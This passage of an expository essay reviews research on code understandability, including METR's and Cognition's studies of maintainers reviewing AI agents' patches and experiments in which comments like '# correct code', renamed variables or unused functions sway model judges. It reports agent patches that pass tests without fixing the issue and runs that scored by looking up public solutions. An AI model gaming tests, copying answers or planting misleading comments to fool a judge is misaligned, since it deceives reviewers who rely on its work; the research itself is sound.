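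One metric that has done better is Cognitive Complexity, a score that a tool computes from a method's syntax, with a suggested limit of 15 for Java methods. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) tested it against data on human comprehension in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*. According to the summary in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues, 2020), they concluded that the score reliably predicts both how long people need to understand code and how they rate it. This is decent evidence that ratings and effort can correlate when the code differs in how complex its logic is.

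### A made-up score changes the rating

Wyrich and colleagues used Cognitive Complexity to choose three Java methods of equal difficulty, each with a score of 19, and tested how easily they could shift people's opinions of them. The participants were 43 master's students in software engineering. The screen showed a made-up "understandability" score beside each method. One group always saw a 4 and the other an 8, on a scale from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Two practice examples, one easy and one hard, had believable scores of 1 and 9 so that the students would trust the metric.

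For five inputs per method, the students worked out what the code would return and what its documentation said it should return. The researchers had warned them that there might be bugs, so they couldn't rely on the comments alone. The students then rated how hard each method was. The group that saw 4s gave the three methods an average total of 15.4 out of 30, and the group that saw 8s gave 20.8. Both groups averaged 0.37 on the same kind of timed score that Scalabrino and colleagues used. The displayed number therefore changed the students' ratings considerably but had no detectable effect on how well they understood the code. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means that people adjust too little from a number they have already seen.

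The students had worked through the code before rating it, which many reviewers don't do. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022) describes a follow-up in which 206 students and 50 professionals (including six researchers) each rated one of two snippets. Before seeing the snippet, some read that an expert system had scored it 3 out of 10 for difficulty, some read that the score was 8, and a control group read nothing about a score. For the harder snippet, the students' average ratings were 4.7 after the low score, 5.3 without one and 6.2 after the high score. The scores influenced professionals just as much overall, although some of their groups were very small. The experiment collected ratings but didn't test understanding.

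The snippet's standardised effect was still about two and a half times as large as the hint's, so the participants weren't simply repeating what they had been told. But code review has many possible anchors. A tool may display a quality score, as Microsoft's Maintainability Index does with a colour rating, or the author may describe a patch as a simple clean-up. Schnappinger and colleagues hid all such numbers from their experts to avoid anchoring them, but the numbers aren't usually hidden from project reviewers.

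### Poor structure that did slow people down

The strongest evidence that visible structure does matter comes from experiments on anti-patterns, which are recurring poor designs. Politowski, Khomh and colleagues (2020) tested two of them in *A Large Scale Empirical Study of the Impact of Spaghetti Code*. In a Blob, one class does most of the processing while the classes around it mainly hold data. Spaghetti Code, in an object-oriented program, consists of a few objects with very long methods that run through one process from start to finish.

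An earlier experiment with 24 people in Montréal found that one Blob or one piece of Spaghetti Code did not significantly affect comprehension, but one of each together did. The new experiments used code with two Blobs or two pieces of Spaghetti Code, and added 30 participants in Ottawa and 79 in Potenza, Italy, for a total of 133 people and 372 tasks. The researchers took parts of real Java systems and made a second version of each by refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). For a Blob, they split the large class into several smaller ones. Participants worked on one system with the anti-pattern and a different system without it, and answered questions such as where the program implements a certain behaviour or how two classes are related.

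| Code | Average seconds | Correct answers | Reported effort (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Blobs | 155.1 | 60.3% | 52.6 |
| With Blobs | 234.5 | 38.3% | 62.4 |
| Without Spaghetti Code | 184.5 | 52.8% | 55.6 |
| With Spaghetti Code | 257.5 | 27.5% | 65.4 |

People took about 51% longer with Blobs and 40% longer with Spaghetti Code, and they got far fewer answers right. They also reported more effort, so in this case their ratings matched their performance. But they gave those ratings after doing the tasks, and reviewers have to judge code without doing such tasks first.

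The averages combine very different results from the two universities. In Ottawa, both anti-patterns did clear harm. In Potenza, the Blobs made no visible difference, and the results for Spaghetti Code were less clear: reported effort was slightly lower when the anti-pattern was present. The Italian students rated their own software engineering skills lower, and Politowski and colleagues suggest that more skilled people may gain more from the cleaner version. This would fit the coffee-machine experiments, where only senior consultants did better when the work was spread over many classes.

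There is also some evidence from actual changes to code. Scalabrino and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which six graduate students carried out 44 maintenance tasks. Better structure, better organisation and more self-descriptive code each correlated with less effort. The sample is very small, and the correlations don't show whether those qualities reduced the effort. Still, a reviewer is probably right to object to a 3,000-line class or a method that does nine things in a row, and can see either problem without running the code.

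### What one reading can reveal

The closest comparison between experts' opinions and the experience of maintainers comes from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory. In 2003 it invited bids for a web system to track its studies, then hired four companies to build it independently from the same specification. Two outside engineers, one with more than 20 years of experience and the other with 10, assessed how maintainable the four systems were. In 2008 the laboratory moved to a new web platform and hired six developers to adapt the systems and add a reporting feature. Each developer did the same three tasks on two of the systems. Yamashita and Moonen (2012), in *Do code smells reflect important maintainability aspects?*, compared the experts' assessments with what the developers said in daily interviews and at the end of the work. The comparison relies on these accounts and does not include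 total hours or defects for each system.

The experts were right about the worst system, System B, which they had called too complex and very difficult to maintain. The developers agreed. It had many nearly empty classes and its own complicated database library. "I spent more time for understanding than for coding," one developer said. Another deleted code that looked unused, found that the program needed it, and spent considerable effort putting it back.

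The experts judged System A less accurately. They had ranked it as the most maintainable, provided that extensions stayed small. The developers also found it easy to start working with, but then they ran into copied code that they had to change in many places, and classes that did more than their names suggested, such as data access objects that also did a lot of other work. One developer said the hardest part was avoiding breakage, "because things were not always what they seemed to be". All three developers who worked on System D, which the experts had placed second, liked it because it handled similar things in similar ways, so they could work out a change for one class and repeat it in the next.

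All six developers mentioned this consistency, in 27 statements, more than any other factor, but the experts hadn't listed it. The experts had listed comments and standard naming conventions, two of the most visible signs of clean code. In interviews just after the developers had spent days changing the code, only one brought up comments and none mentioned naming conventions, although two complained about names that misdescribed what the code did. Developers talk about whatever got in their way, so good comments could have helped without anyone mentioning them.

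Avidan and Feitelson tested how much ordinary variable names help readers by showing people six real functions from utility libraries, either with their original names or with the names replaced by *a*, *b*, *c* and so on. For three of the functions, the original names made no significant difference to how long people took, and Feitelson reports that every mistake people made was on a version with the original names. Presumably the developers who chose those names thought they were clear, and a reviewer who checked only that the names were real words would have agreed.

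Tools that look for code smells would have caught some of the problems at Simula. Yamashita and Moonen compared the standard definitions of smells with the 13 factors from the interviews. The definitions fully covered one factor, duplicated code, and partly covered eight, including simplicity, consistency and logic spread over many classes. They did not cover the other four: misleading names, the separation of the system into layers, defects already in the code, and how well the system suited its technical platform. A careful reader can sometimes judge names and layers, but finding existing defects usually takes tests. In System C, the developers spent a lot of time fixing old bugs before they could finish their tasks.

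What reviewers can judge also depends on how much of the code they see. The experts who rated the 519 classes saw each class alone, so they couldn't tell whether another class duplicated its code or relied on its internal details. Schnappinger and colleagues consider both major aspects of software quality, but left them out because checking them would have taken too long. A reviewer looking at a diff has the same problem unless they open the surrounding files.

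Other maintenance problems depend on events outside the code. At Simula, two widely used interfaces required the identifier of every employee and publication to be a whole number. The old platform used whole numbers, but the new one used text, and the developers couldn't simply replace the interfaces because the code behind them also relied on numbers. One of the experts had warned in general terms about hidden requirements that surface when a system moves, but a reviewer could have singled out this one only by knowing that the laboratory would change platforms five years later.

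## Project maintainers reviewing patches written by AI agents

The experts at Simula assessed whole systems, but a project's maintainers usually see one patch at a time and accept it or send it back. Coding agents now write many of these patches. In 2026, two organisations published evidence on what maintainers think of them. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had maintainers review agents' patches directly. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards and then scored patches against them. Both report cases of maintainers rejecting working code. Neither organisation had anyone change the code afterwards, so their evidence covers maintainers' approval, and other experiments are needed to measure how hard agents' code is to change later.

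### What reviewers ask authors to change

Reviewers asked for more than working code long before AI agents wrote patches. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects that reviewers had found, 388 in nine industrial reviews of C and C++ code and 371 in 23 student reviews of Java code. About 75% did not affect the software's visible behavior. Mäntylä and Lassenius call these evolvability defects because fixing them should make the code easier to understand and modify. They include poor names, missing comments and bad indentation, as well as structural problems.

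*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) classified more than 1,400 changes made during code review in two open-source projects. It found about three changes for maintainability to every one that fixed the program's behaviour.

So most of what reviewers ask for is supposed to help whoever works on the code next. But both teams classified changes as maintainability improvements by type, so a request to rename a variable counts even if the new name never helps anybody. The ratio also doesn't mean that reviewers care less about whether code works, because programmers normally test their code before submitting it, which probably removes many functional faults before review.

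These counts don't show how much a quality problem affects the final decision, because an author who gets a comment about naming can fix the name in a minute and resubmit. Testing whether maintainers would reject working code over such problems requires giving them working code and recording whether they accept it.

### Patches that had already passed the tests

Developers often test coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the project's code as it stood at the time, and writes a patch. An automated grader then runs tests, which the patch either passes or fails.

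In March 2026 METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed. It recruited four active maintainers by email: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written for the same projects, all of which the projects had already merged.

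METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects on GitHub and asked the maintainers to review them as they normally would. It had removed leftover debugging files, since nobody had told the agents to delete them. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They may have guessed some, because models have recognisable habits and a maintainer might remember an old patch.

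Maintainers reviewed several patches for the same issue, each from a different model. METR checked whether they became stricter or more lenient as they went along and found no such trend.

Unlike in an ordinary review, the projects' automatic checks weren't available, because the versions of the code were too old, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also told them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. That favoured the agents, since projects normally expect contributors to include tests.

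The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any request. They also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

### A second look at merged code

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them years before. They still rated the human patches, on average, 90% of the way to being mergeable, and gave about 85% of them a rating of at least 80%. METR takes this as a sign that the last step to acceptance is partly subjective. The projects' standards may also have tightened since, and the maintainers reviewed the patches without their usual automatic checks.

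Whatever the causes, a single acceptance is weak evidence about a patch, because about one in three accepted patches would have been rejected on another reading of the same code. Schnappinger and colleagues saw similar disagreement between experts rating Java classes on a scale, but here the disagreement is over whether the code should go into the project.

METR allowed for this noise by dividing the maintainers' acceptance rate for each model by the rate for human patches:

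$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of issues with an acceptable patch}}{0.68}$$

Suppose maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues. Patches as good as the human ones would have scored only 68%, so the model's adjusted rate is 34% divided by 68%, or 50%. The grader's scores stay the same because all the human patches pass its tests. If the model passes the tests on 60% of issues, the gap between its test pass rate and its maintainer acceptance rate is 26 percentage points before the adjustment and 10 points after it.

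For the five real models, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it, with a standard error of 2.7. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for noise. All three projects had a gap, which was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the difference between them may be due as much to the individual maintainers as to the projects.

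These calculations count every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. METR had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch. The 31 weren't a random sample, but they suggest that the assumption introduces little error.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that every rejection of a human patch is noise and that maintainers never accept a patch they should have rejected. If they mistakenly accept one in ten of the patches they should reject, a raw rate of 34% means that about 41% of the patches are good enough, not 50%, so the adjustment would overstate the agents' performance. It would understate their performance if the maintainers had recognised some of the old human patches and accepted them for that reason, because the true baseline would then be below 68%.

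The two average gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%. For the gap to disappear, the true baseline would have to be much lower, at around 39%, which would mean that maintainers normally reject most of the code their own projects have merged. The gap is very probably real, though its size is uncertain.

METR is less sure whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

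### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't properly fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor. Only in the last case are they rejecting code that works. Some of the gap comes from maintainers reading the code and catching faults that the tests missed.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude 4 Opus barely improved the acceptance rate, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly by writing better code. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

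METR's category of code quality covers verbose code and code that ignores a project's conventions. Either could slow down the next programmer. All six developers who worked on the Simula systems talked about consistency, and a patch that ignores a project's conventions makes the codebase less consistent. But a maintainer can also object to wording or layout that would never slow anyone down. METR recorded only one main reason per patch, so its study can't show how many of the objections were of each kind. The study shows that maintainers reject working code on grounds of quality, but not whether the patches they accepted would be easier to change than the ones they rejected.

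The human patches could help to answer that. The projects merged them long ago, so their histories contain every later edit to the same lines. If the third that the maintainers rejected on second reading had since needed more corrections than the others, that would be evidence that the maintainers had found real problems. METR didn't attempt this comparison, and 47 patches would be a small sample.

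The patches were also short, with the human ones in the sample changing about 17 lines on average. That leaves little room for choices like the one between `calc` and `order_total`, or between Observer and a hard-coded display. A maintainer reading 17 lines mostly judges local matters, such as whether the fix is in the right function and matches the surrounding code. METR's results therefore have little bearing on whether maintainers overvalue design patterns and layers.

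METR warns against reading the results as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor would read the comments and revise. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The study used one benchmark and one set of software for running the agents, and the newest model in it, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now several generations old. METR adds that the maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more of the code.

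### Standards written down in advance

Cognition built the FrontierCode benchmark to capture a maintainer's judgement without having a maintainer read every patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers built from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent gets a short request and the project's general guidance on testing and style, and has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would. The maintainer writes a rubric that should be complete enough that they would merge any patch satisfying it.

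Different parts of the rubric need different checks:

| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch does what the request asked | Runs tests, which a model may first adapt to the names the agent chose |
| Existing code still works, and the build and style checks pass | Runs the relevant commands |
| The agent's new tests are useful | Runs them on the old code, where they should fail |
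| The patch changes only what it needs to | Compares the changed files and lines with set limits |
| The code follows conventions, has a sound design and reads well | A model judge scores the diff against written instructions |

Some rubric items are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. Others cover qualities such as style and readability that wouldn't necessarily stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. One that meets them all gets credit for every item it passes, according to the items' weights:

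$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any blocker fails} \\ \dfrac{\text{weight of the items passed}}{\text{weight of all items}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the blockers carry six points and the other items four. A patch that meets every blocker but earns only one point for style scores 70%, while a well-commented patch that breaks one blocker scores zero. An agent therefore can't easily win approval through polish alone, though polish can still decide which of two acceptable patches scores higher.

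Blockers can cover more than whether the code works, such as performance or how much of the codebase a patch touches. Lu and colleagues think a good patch leaves unrelated files alone and avoids unnecessary refactoring. The scope check can list files that the agent may or may not change, limit the number of changed lines, or use a model to check that a change stays inside one function.

Limits like these make a patch quick to review and less likely to break something far away, but they don't always make the code easier to maintain. Copying ten lines into a second function produces a small diff in one file. Moving them into a shared helper changes both places, but the next programmer then has to fix any fault in those lines only once. Maintainers who set the limit for a particular task can allow for this, and FrontierCode's maintainers set the limits for their own tasks. If the limit is too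 strict, though, it favours the reviewer's convenience over the later programmer's.

The bottom row of the table matters most for the comparison with METR. In FrontierCode, maintainers defined good code for each task, but a model judge applies their instructions to the agents' patches. The results therefore predict whether maintainers would approve a patch, whereas METR recorded maintainers' actual decisions.

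Lu and colleagues took several steps to make that prediction reliable. Each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote an unusual but valid solution to see whether the rubric would wrongly fail it. Devin looked for further loopholes. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separated them and ranked them correctly, and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task.

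They report 81% fewer misclassifications than SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of this type, but elsewhere in the announcement the 81% refers only to wrong solutions that pass. Either way, the figure measures errors in telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, not how often the model judge and a maintainer would agree on whether a correct patch reads well.

### One warning, two patches

Lu and colleagues describe in detail a task from jsonschema, a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The agent had to write a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always writes to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems. It also had to use the function for every warning in the codebase.

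A minimal version of the function might look like this:

```cpp
auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream & {
  return std::cerr << "warning: ";
}
```

It writes the prefix to `std::cerr`, which is C++'s name for standard error, and hands the same stream back so that the caller can add the message. That is simple enough for a warning of one line. Some of the project's warnings run over several lines, and there are two ways to write those:

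```cpp
// Version A: the whole message goes through the function
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Some references may stop working.\n";

// Version B: only the first line does
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Some references may stop working.\n";
```

One of the task's blockers requires version A, but Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in Cognition's comparison at the time, consistently wrote version B. Both versions print the same text, so a test that checks the output can't distinguish them.

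Now suppose the project decides to send its warnings to a log file. A programmer opens `LOG_WARNING` and replaces `std::cerr` with the file:

```cpp
auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream & {
  return log_file << "warning: ";
}
```

The one-line change is enough in version A, but in version B it sends only the first line of each long warning to the file, while the rest still appears on the user's screen. To fix this, the programmer has to find every `std::cerr` line that continues a warning, and nothing in those lines distinguishes them from other error output. A programmer who doesn't know about them will probably see warnings arriving in the file and stop there.

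As Lu and colleagues put it, version B assumes that `LOG_WARNING` and `std::cerr` will always be the same stream. The maintainer's objection to this is a strong one on maintainability grounds, because it identifies a later change that would go wrong and explains how. The objection isn't about appearance, since version B is at least as tidy as version A and a hurried reader might well approve it.

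It is still a prediction, because both versions are equally easy to edit if the project only rewords its warnings and never redirects them. A maintainer could also reject version B simply because the request covered all warnings and this patch sends only part of each long one through the new function. Cognition picked the example to show what its benchmark can catch. Other blockers may guard against less likely changes, or may just record what a maintainer is used to. Telling them apart would require making the change the maintainer feared to both accepted and rejected patches for the same task.

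### Stricter tasks in version 2.0

Cognition released a new version in October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the tasks come from 55% more repositories than in version 1.1, have 43% more blockers, and now include security fixes and performance work. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, in codebases that are 25% larger. Larger changes leave more room for design decisions, which METR's short patches mostly lacked.

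The new version also gives more weight to what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that aren't stated in the request but that an agent should be able to infer. If a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both. A patch that fixes only the reported case can look clean in a diff, because the diff doesn't show the code that the agent should have changed but didn't. Someone would then have to fix the other case later, so the omission is a maintenance problem as well as a fault in how the program behaves, and the rubric doesn't need to separate the two.

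Cognition also audited its reference solutions. The reference now differs from the project's merged patch in 80% of the tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Some of the differences may come from adapting the task, but the audits often found edge cases that the merged patch handled incorrectly. In one project, an agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. METR's maintainers had second thoughts about a third of the merged patches they saw, while Cognition's closer checking found actual faults in code that had passed review.

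In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led the benchmark with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* then reported 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, against the same 13.4% for Opus 4.8. On version 2.0, Cognition reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch, 45.5%, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Both had scored about ten points higher on version 1.1. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, which had been about seven points behind Opus 5.5 on the older version, fell by about 20 points, to 28.6% and 26.3%. Two weeks later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in Anthropic's own comparison.

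Agents can get some of this credit unfairly, since many of the original patches are public. A copied patch might well satisfy a maintainer, but it wouldn't be evidence of the agent's judgement. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that runs that looked up solutions online already scored zero in the intermediate version. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* applies the same penalty in its own run of version 2.0, which has 132 tasks and three attempts at each.

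The 49.1% score also combines different kinds of failure. A patch can score zero for a wrong result, a missed second bug, a diff that is too large or a design the maintainer won't accept, so the score doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of the working code. METR's reviewers, by contrast, had to identify the kind of problem. Cognition would need to publish the failures broken down by blocker to show how much of the shortfall on version 2.0 comes from code that works but would be awkward to change.

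## Model judges shown the same program with its surface changed

FrontierCode relies on a model judge to decide whether a patch follows conventions and reads well. An easy way to test such a judge is to edit a program in a way that doesn't affect what it does, then ask for a second verdict. If the verdict changes, the judge was responding to the surface. Nearly all experiments of this kind ask the judge whether code works, because running tests can show the right answer. They therefore measure how much a program's surface affects judgements of correctness, and none of them measures how easy the code would be to change.

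### Six edits that leave behaviour alone

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 beginners' contest problems for each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem they picked one human submission that was correct and one that gave wrong answers, 2,000 programs in all. They deleted the original comments, then made six edited copies of every program. Applied to the shop's `calc` function, the edits would look like this:

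| Edit | What changes | Example in `calc` |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared correctness | A comment at the top says the code is right | `# correct code` |
| Authority | A comment credits an expert | `# An expert wrote this, so it works.` |
| Reverse authority | A comment credits a beginner | `# A beginner wrote this; it may be wrong.` |
| Misleading task | Two or three comments misdescribe the code | `# Counts the items in the order.` |
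| Variable renaming | Random letters replace every variable name | `t` becomes `qLzVbTmEoRwKdXnYsHcAfJgP` |
| Illusory complexity | A function appears that nothing calls | An unrelated function above `calc` |

None of these edits affects whether the program works, so a reliable judge of correctness would give all seven versions the same verdict. Some of them should change a verdict on maintainability, because false comments, meaningless names and unused functions make the code harder for the next programmer to work on.

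Six models served as judges. Each saw the problem and one program, and was prompted to reason through the code before answering "correct" or "incorrect". The table gives the Python results for four of them. In each pair, the first number is for correct programs and the second for faulty ones. The top row shows the percentage of programs the judge accepted before any edit, and the other rows show the change from that figure in percentage points.

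| Edit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (% accepted) | 84.7 / 36.9 | 79.7 / 36.5 | 64.2 / 19.3 | 49.0 / 16.5 |
| Self-declared correctness | +7.5 / +12.1 | +8.4 / +11.7 | +18.6 / +15.4 | +34.3 / +25.4 |
| Authority | −0.1 / +2.3 | +1.6 / +3.3 | −1.0 / −0.6 | −2.8 / 0.0 |
| Reverse authority | −5.1 / −7.9 | −3.7 / −4.3 | −11.0 / −6.1 | +0.5 / −1.4 |
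| Misleading task | −24.2 / −19.4 | −10.9 / −13.0 | −15.5 / −4.8 | −24.5 / −9.5 |
| Variable renaming | +2.6 / +7.7 | +4.6 / +11.7 | +8.8 / +11.7 | +1.0 / +1.6 |
| Illusory complexity | −7.0 / −4.1 | +1.9 / +6.7 | −3.5 / +0.5 | −4.6 / +0.7 |

Adding the comment `# correct code`, which anyone who submits code can do, made every judge more lenient. Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance rate rose from about half to 83% for correct programs and from 17% to 42% for faulty ones. Its overall accuracy also rose, from 66% to 71%, because it had been rejecting so much correct code. That gain was luck, since the comment appeared on correct and faulty programs alike.

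False comments reduced acceptance the most, shifting accuracy by an average of 15.3 points across all judges and languages. Moon and colleagues observe that larger models weren't more resistant, since the false comments affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3.1 70B more than the 8B version. The Llama comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 8B model accepted only 12% of correct Python programs to begin with, so its acceptance rate couldn't fall much further.

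Praise for the author had little effect, while calling the author a beginner shifted accuracy by 5.6 points on average, almost always towards rejection.

Surprisingly, replacing names with random letters made judges more likely to accept a program in 80% of the comparisons. When the researchers varied the length of the names, using Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, one random letter made the judge stricter, but two or more made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may read long names as a sign of sophistication. Another possible explanation is that the judges failed to follow the logic and so missed faults. This fits the table, where all four judges became more lenient towards faulty programs than towards correct ones. Either way, the result doesn't show a preference for code that looks clean, since few people would consider a name of 24 random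 letters clean.

Moon and colleagues published some of the judges' written reasoning, which supports the duller explanation in at least one case. The contest problem in that case is to find the fewest power strips, each with *A* sockets, needed to turn one socket into at least *B*. The faulty submission prints 0 if *B* is smaller than *A*, so it prints 0 when each strip has four sockets and two are needed, although the correct answer is 1. The judge noticed this error in the unedited version and rejected it. After the renaming, the judge wrote that 0 was the correct output and accepted the program.

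The comment `# correct code` had a different effect on the same submission. The judge's reasoning still included the remark that the output should be 1, but the verdict was "correct".

### Functions that nothing calls

Illusory complexity is the edit closest to needless structure. In Python it might look like this:

```python
def largest_gap(values):
    values = sorted(values)
    return max(b - a for a, b in zip(values, values[1:]))

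def calc(o):
    t = 0
    for i in o.items:
        t += i.price * i.quantity
    if o.customer.is_member:
        t = t * 0.9
    return t
```

Nothing calls `largest_gap`, so the shop's totals stay the same. Moon and colleagues took their unused functions from correct answers to other contest problems, so each was working code with a plausible purpose, but not one the program needed. In Python, the added function was on average nearly two-thirds as long as the original program.

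Adding one unused function changed accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and the direction depended on the judge. GPT-4o accepted fewer correct programs in all five languages, while Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more in all five. In one case, a program correctly calculated a travel time with a formula ending in "− 1 + 5". With an unused factorial function added, the judge rejected the program, called the formula wrong and offered a correction ending in "+ 4", which gives the same number.

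The researchers then added more functions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the results:

| Unused functions | Average length of correct programs | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 327 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 558 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 579 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 981 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 1,463 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 1,938 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

When programs contained six or eight unused functions, the judge accepted more than half of those that gave wrong answers. It also became worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones, because its acceptance rate rose faster for the faulty ones.

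This is decent evidence that padding can win approval, but weaker evidence about structure. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate apparent complexity from length, and eight unrelated functions may also hide a fault that would stand out in a short program. They ran this part only with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had also judged programs more favourably with a single function. GPT-4o might have kept marking programs down.

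An unused function also differs from an unnecessary layer. The discount class in `order_total` runs on every order, so anyone tracing the total has to read it. A reader can skip `largest_gap` after checking that nothing calls it, though even that check takes some care, as the developer at Simula found after deleting code that only looked unused. To test judges on over-engineering, an experimenter would need to add unnecessary layers that run as part of the program.

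### Reasoning first, or writing tests first

The effects remained even though the judges in all these comparisons reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases from the problem statement and then simulate the tests on the Python code, without running anything.

This helped against false comments, which now reduced acceptance of correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. It had almost no effect on `# correct code`, which still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points. It also lowered the judge's accuracy on unedited programs from 71.6% to about 67%, mainly because the judge rejected more of the correct ones. Running the tests is a better option when that is possible.

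Experiments on how models read code give similar results. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to predict what programs would output, which tested comprehension and involved no judging. Misleading text in the code cut their performance by 23.2% on average, and by 13.8% when they reasoned step by step. Lam and colleagues conclude that models often rely on the words around the code instead of following its logic. A judge that does this could be misled by any comment that sounds informative.

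### Order, names and comments across 26 judges

Moon and colleagues' judges date from 2024 and early 2025, before most developers had models trained to reason at length. *CodeJudgeBench* tests 26 judges, some trained to reason this way and some not. It contains 5,352 pairs of answers to contest problems, and the judge has to pick the right answer from each pair, where the other is wrong. The answers are programs, repairs to broken programs, or test cases.

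Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the judges that Moon and colleagues used, averaged 59% at telling which program works, where guessing would score 50%. The best reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82%. This may partly explain why small edits affected the older judges so much, since a judge that can barely tell which program works has little besides the surface to judge by.

Better judges were more consistent in some respects. Swapping the order of the two answers changed accuracy by up to 14 percentage points for some judges, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose whichever came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the least position bias. Deleting the comments from the programs lowered accuracy for ten of the 12 judges tested, but the average across all 12 fell only from 70.3% to 69.3%. *CodeJudgeBench* calls this decline significant, which seems strong for a drop of one percentage point. The drop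 also isn't clear evidence of bias, because an accurate comment can help a judge work out what the code is meant to do.

The expanded 2026 version of *CodeJudgeBench* added surface changes like those in Moon and colleagues' experiment. All of its judges, including the reasoning models, which judge more accurately than the others, were sensitive to variable names, misleading comments and the order of presentation.

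Judges also varied in how well they assessed code from different models, even after adjusting for how hard each model's answers were to judge overall. QwQ, for instance, did much better on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on those by two Gemini models. *CodeJudgeBench* suggests that coding style could be the reason, but the models may also make different mistakes, and a given judge may catch some of them more easily than others.

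A description of the code can also change a model's judgment when the code itself is unchanged. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used the same pairs of answers and added a note about them to the judge's prompt. In one condition, the note described the first answer as a revision refined for clarity and correctness, and the second as the original draft. On repair tasks, this note raised the accuracy of the small open model Qwen3-4B from 74% to 84% when the first answer was right, and lowered it from 80% to 68% when the first answer was wrong.

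Some flattering notes made judges less likely to choose the answer they praised. Qwen3-4B chose the first answer less often when the note called it extended and highly detailed. A GPT-based judge picked the correct test case 77.5% of the time without a note, but only 62.5% when a note said that answer had rich formatting and engaging trivia. A claim of refinement, by contrast, made a different judge more likely to choose an answer. The open-model figures need some caution, since Zhao and colleagues report that a general-purpose Qwen set-up gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs. But the pattern resembles the anchoring that Wyrich and colleagues found in students.

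### The Faros audit

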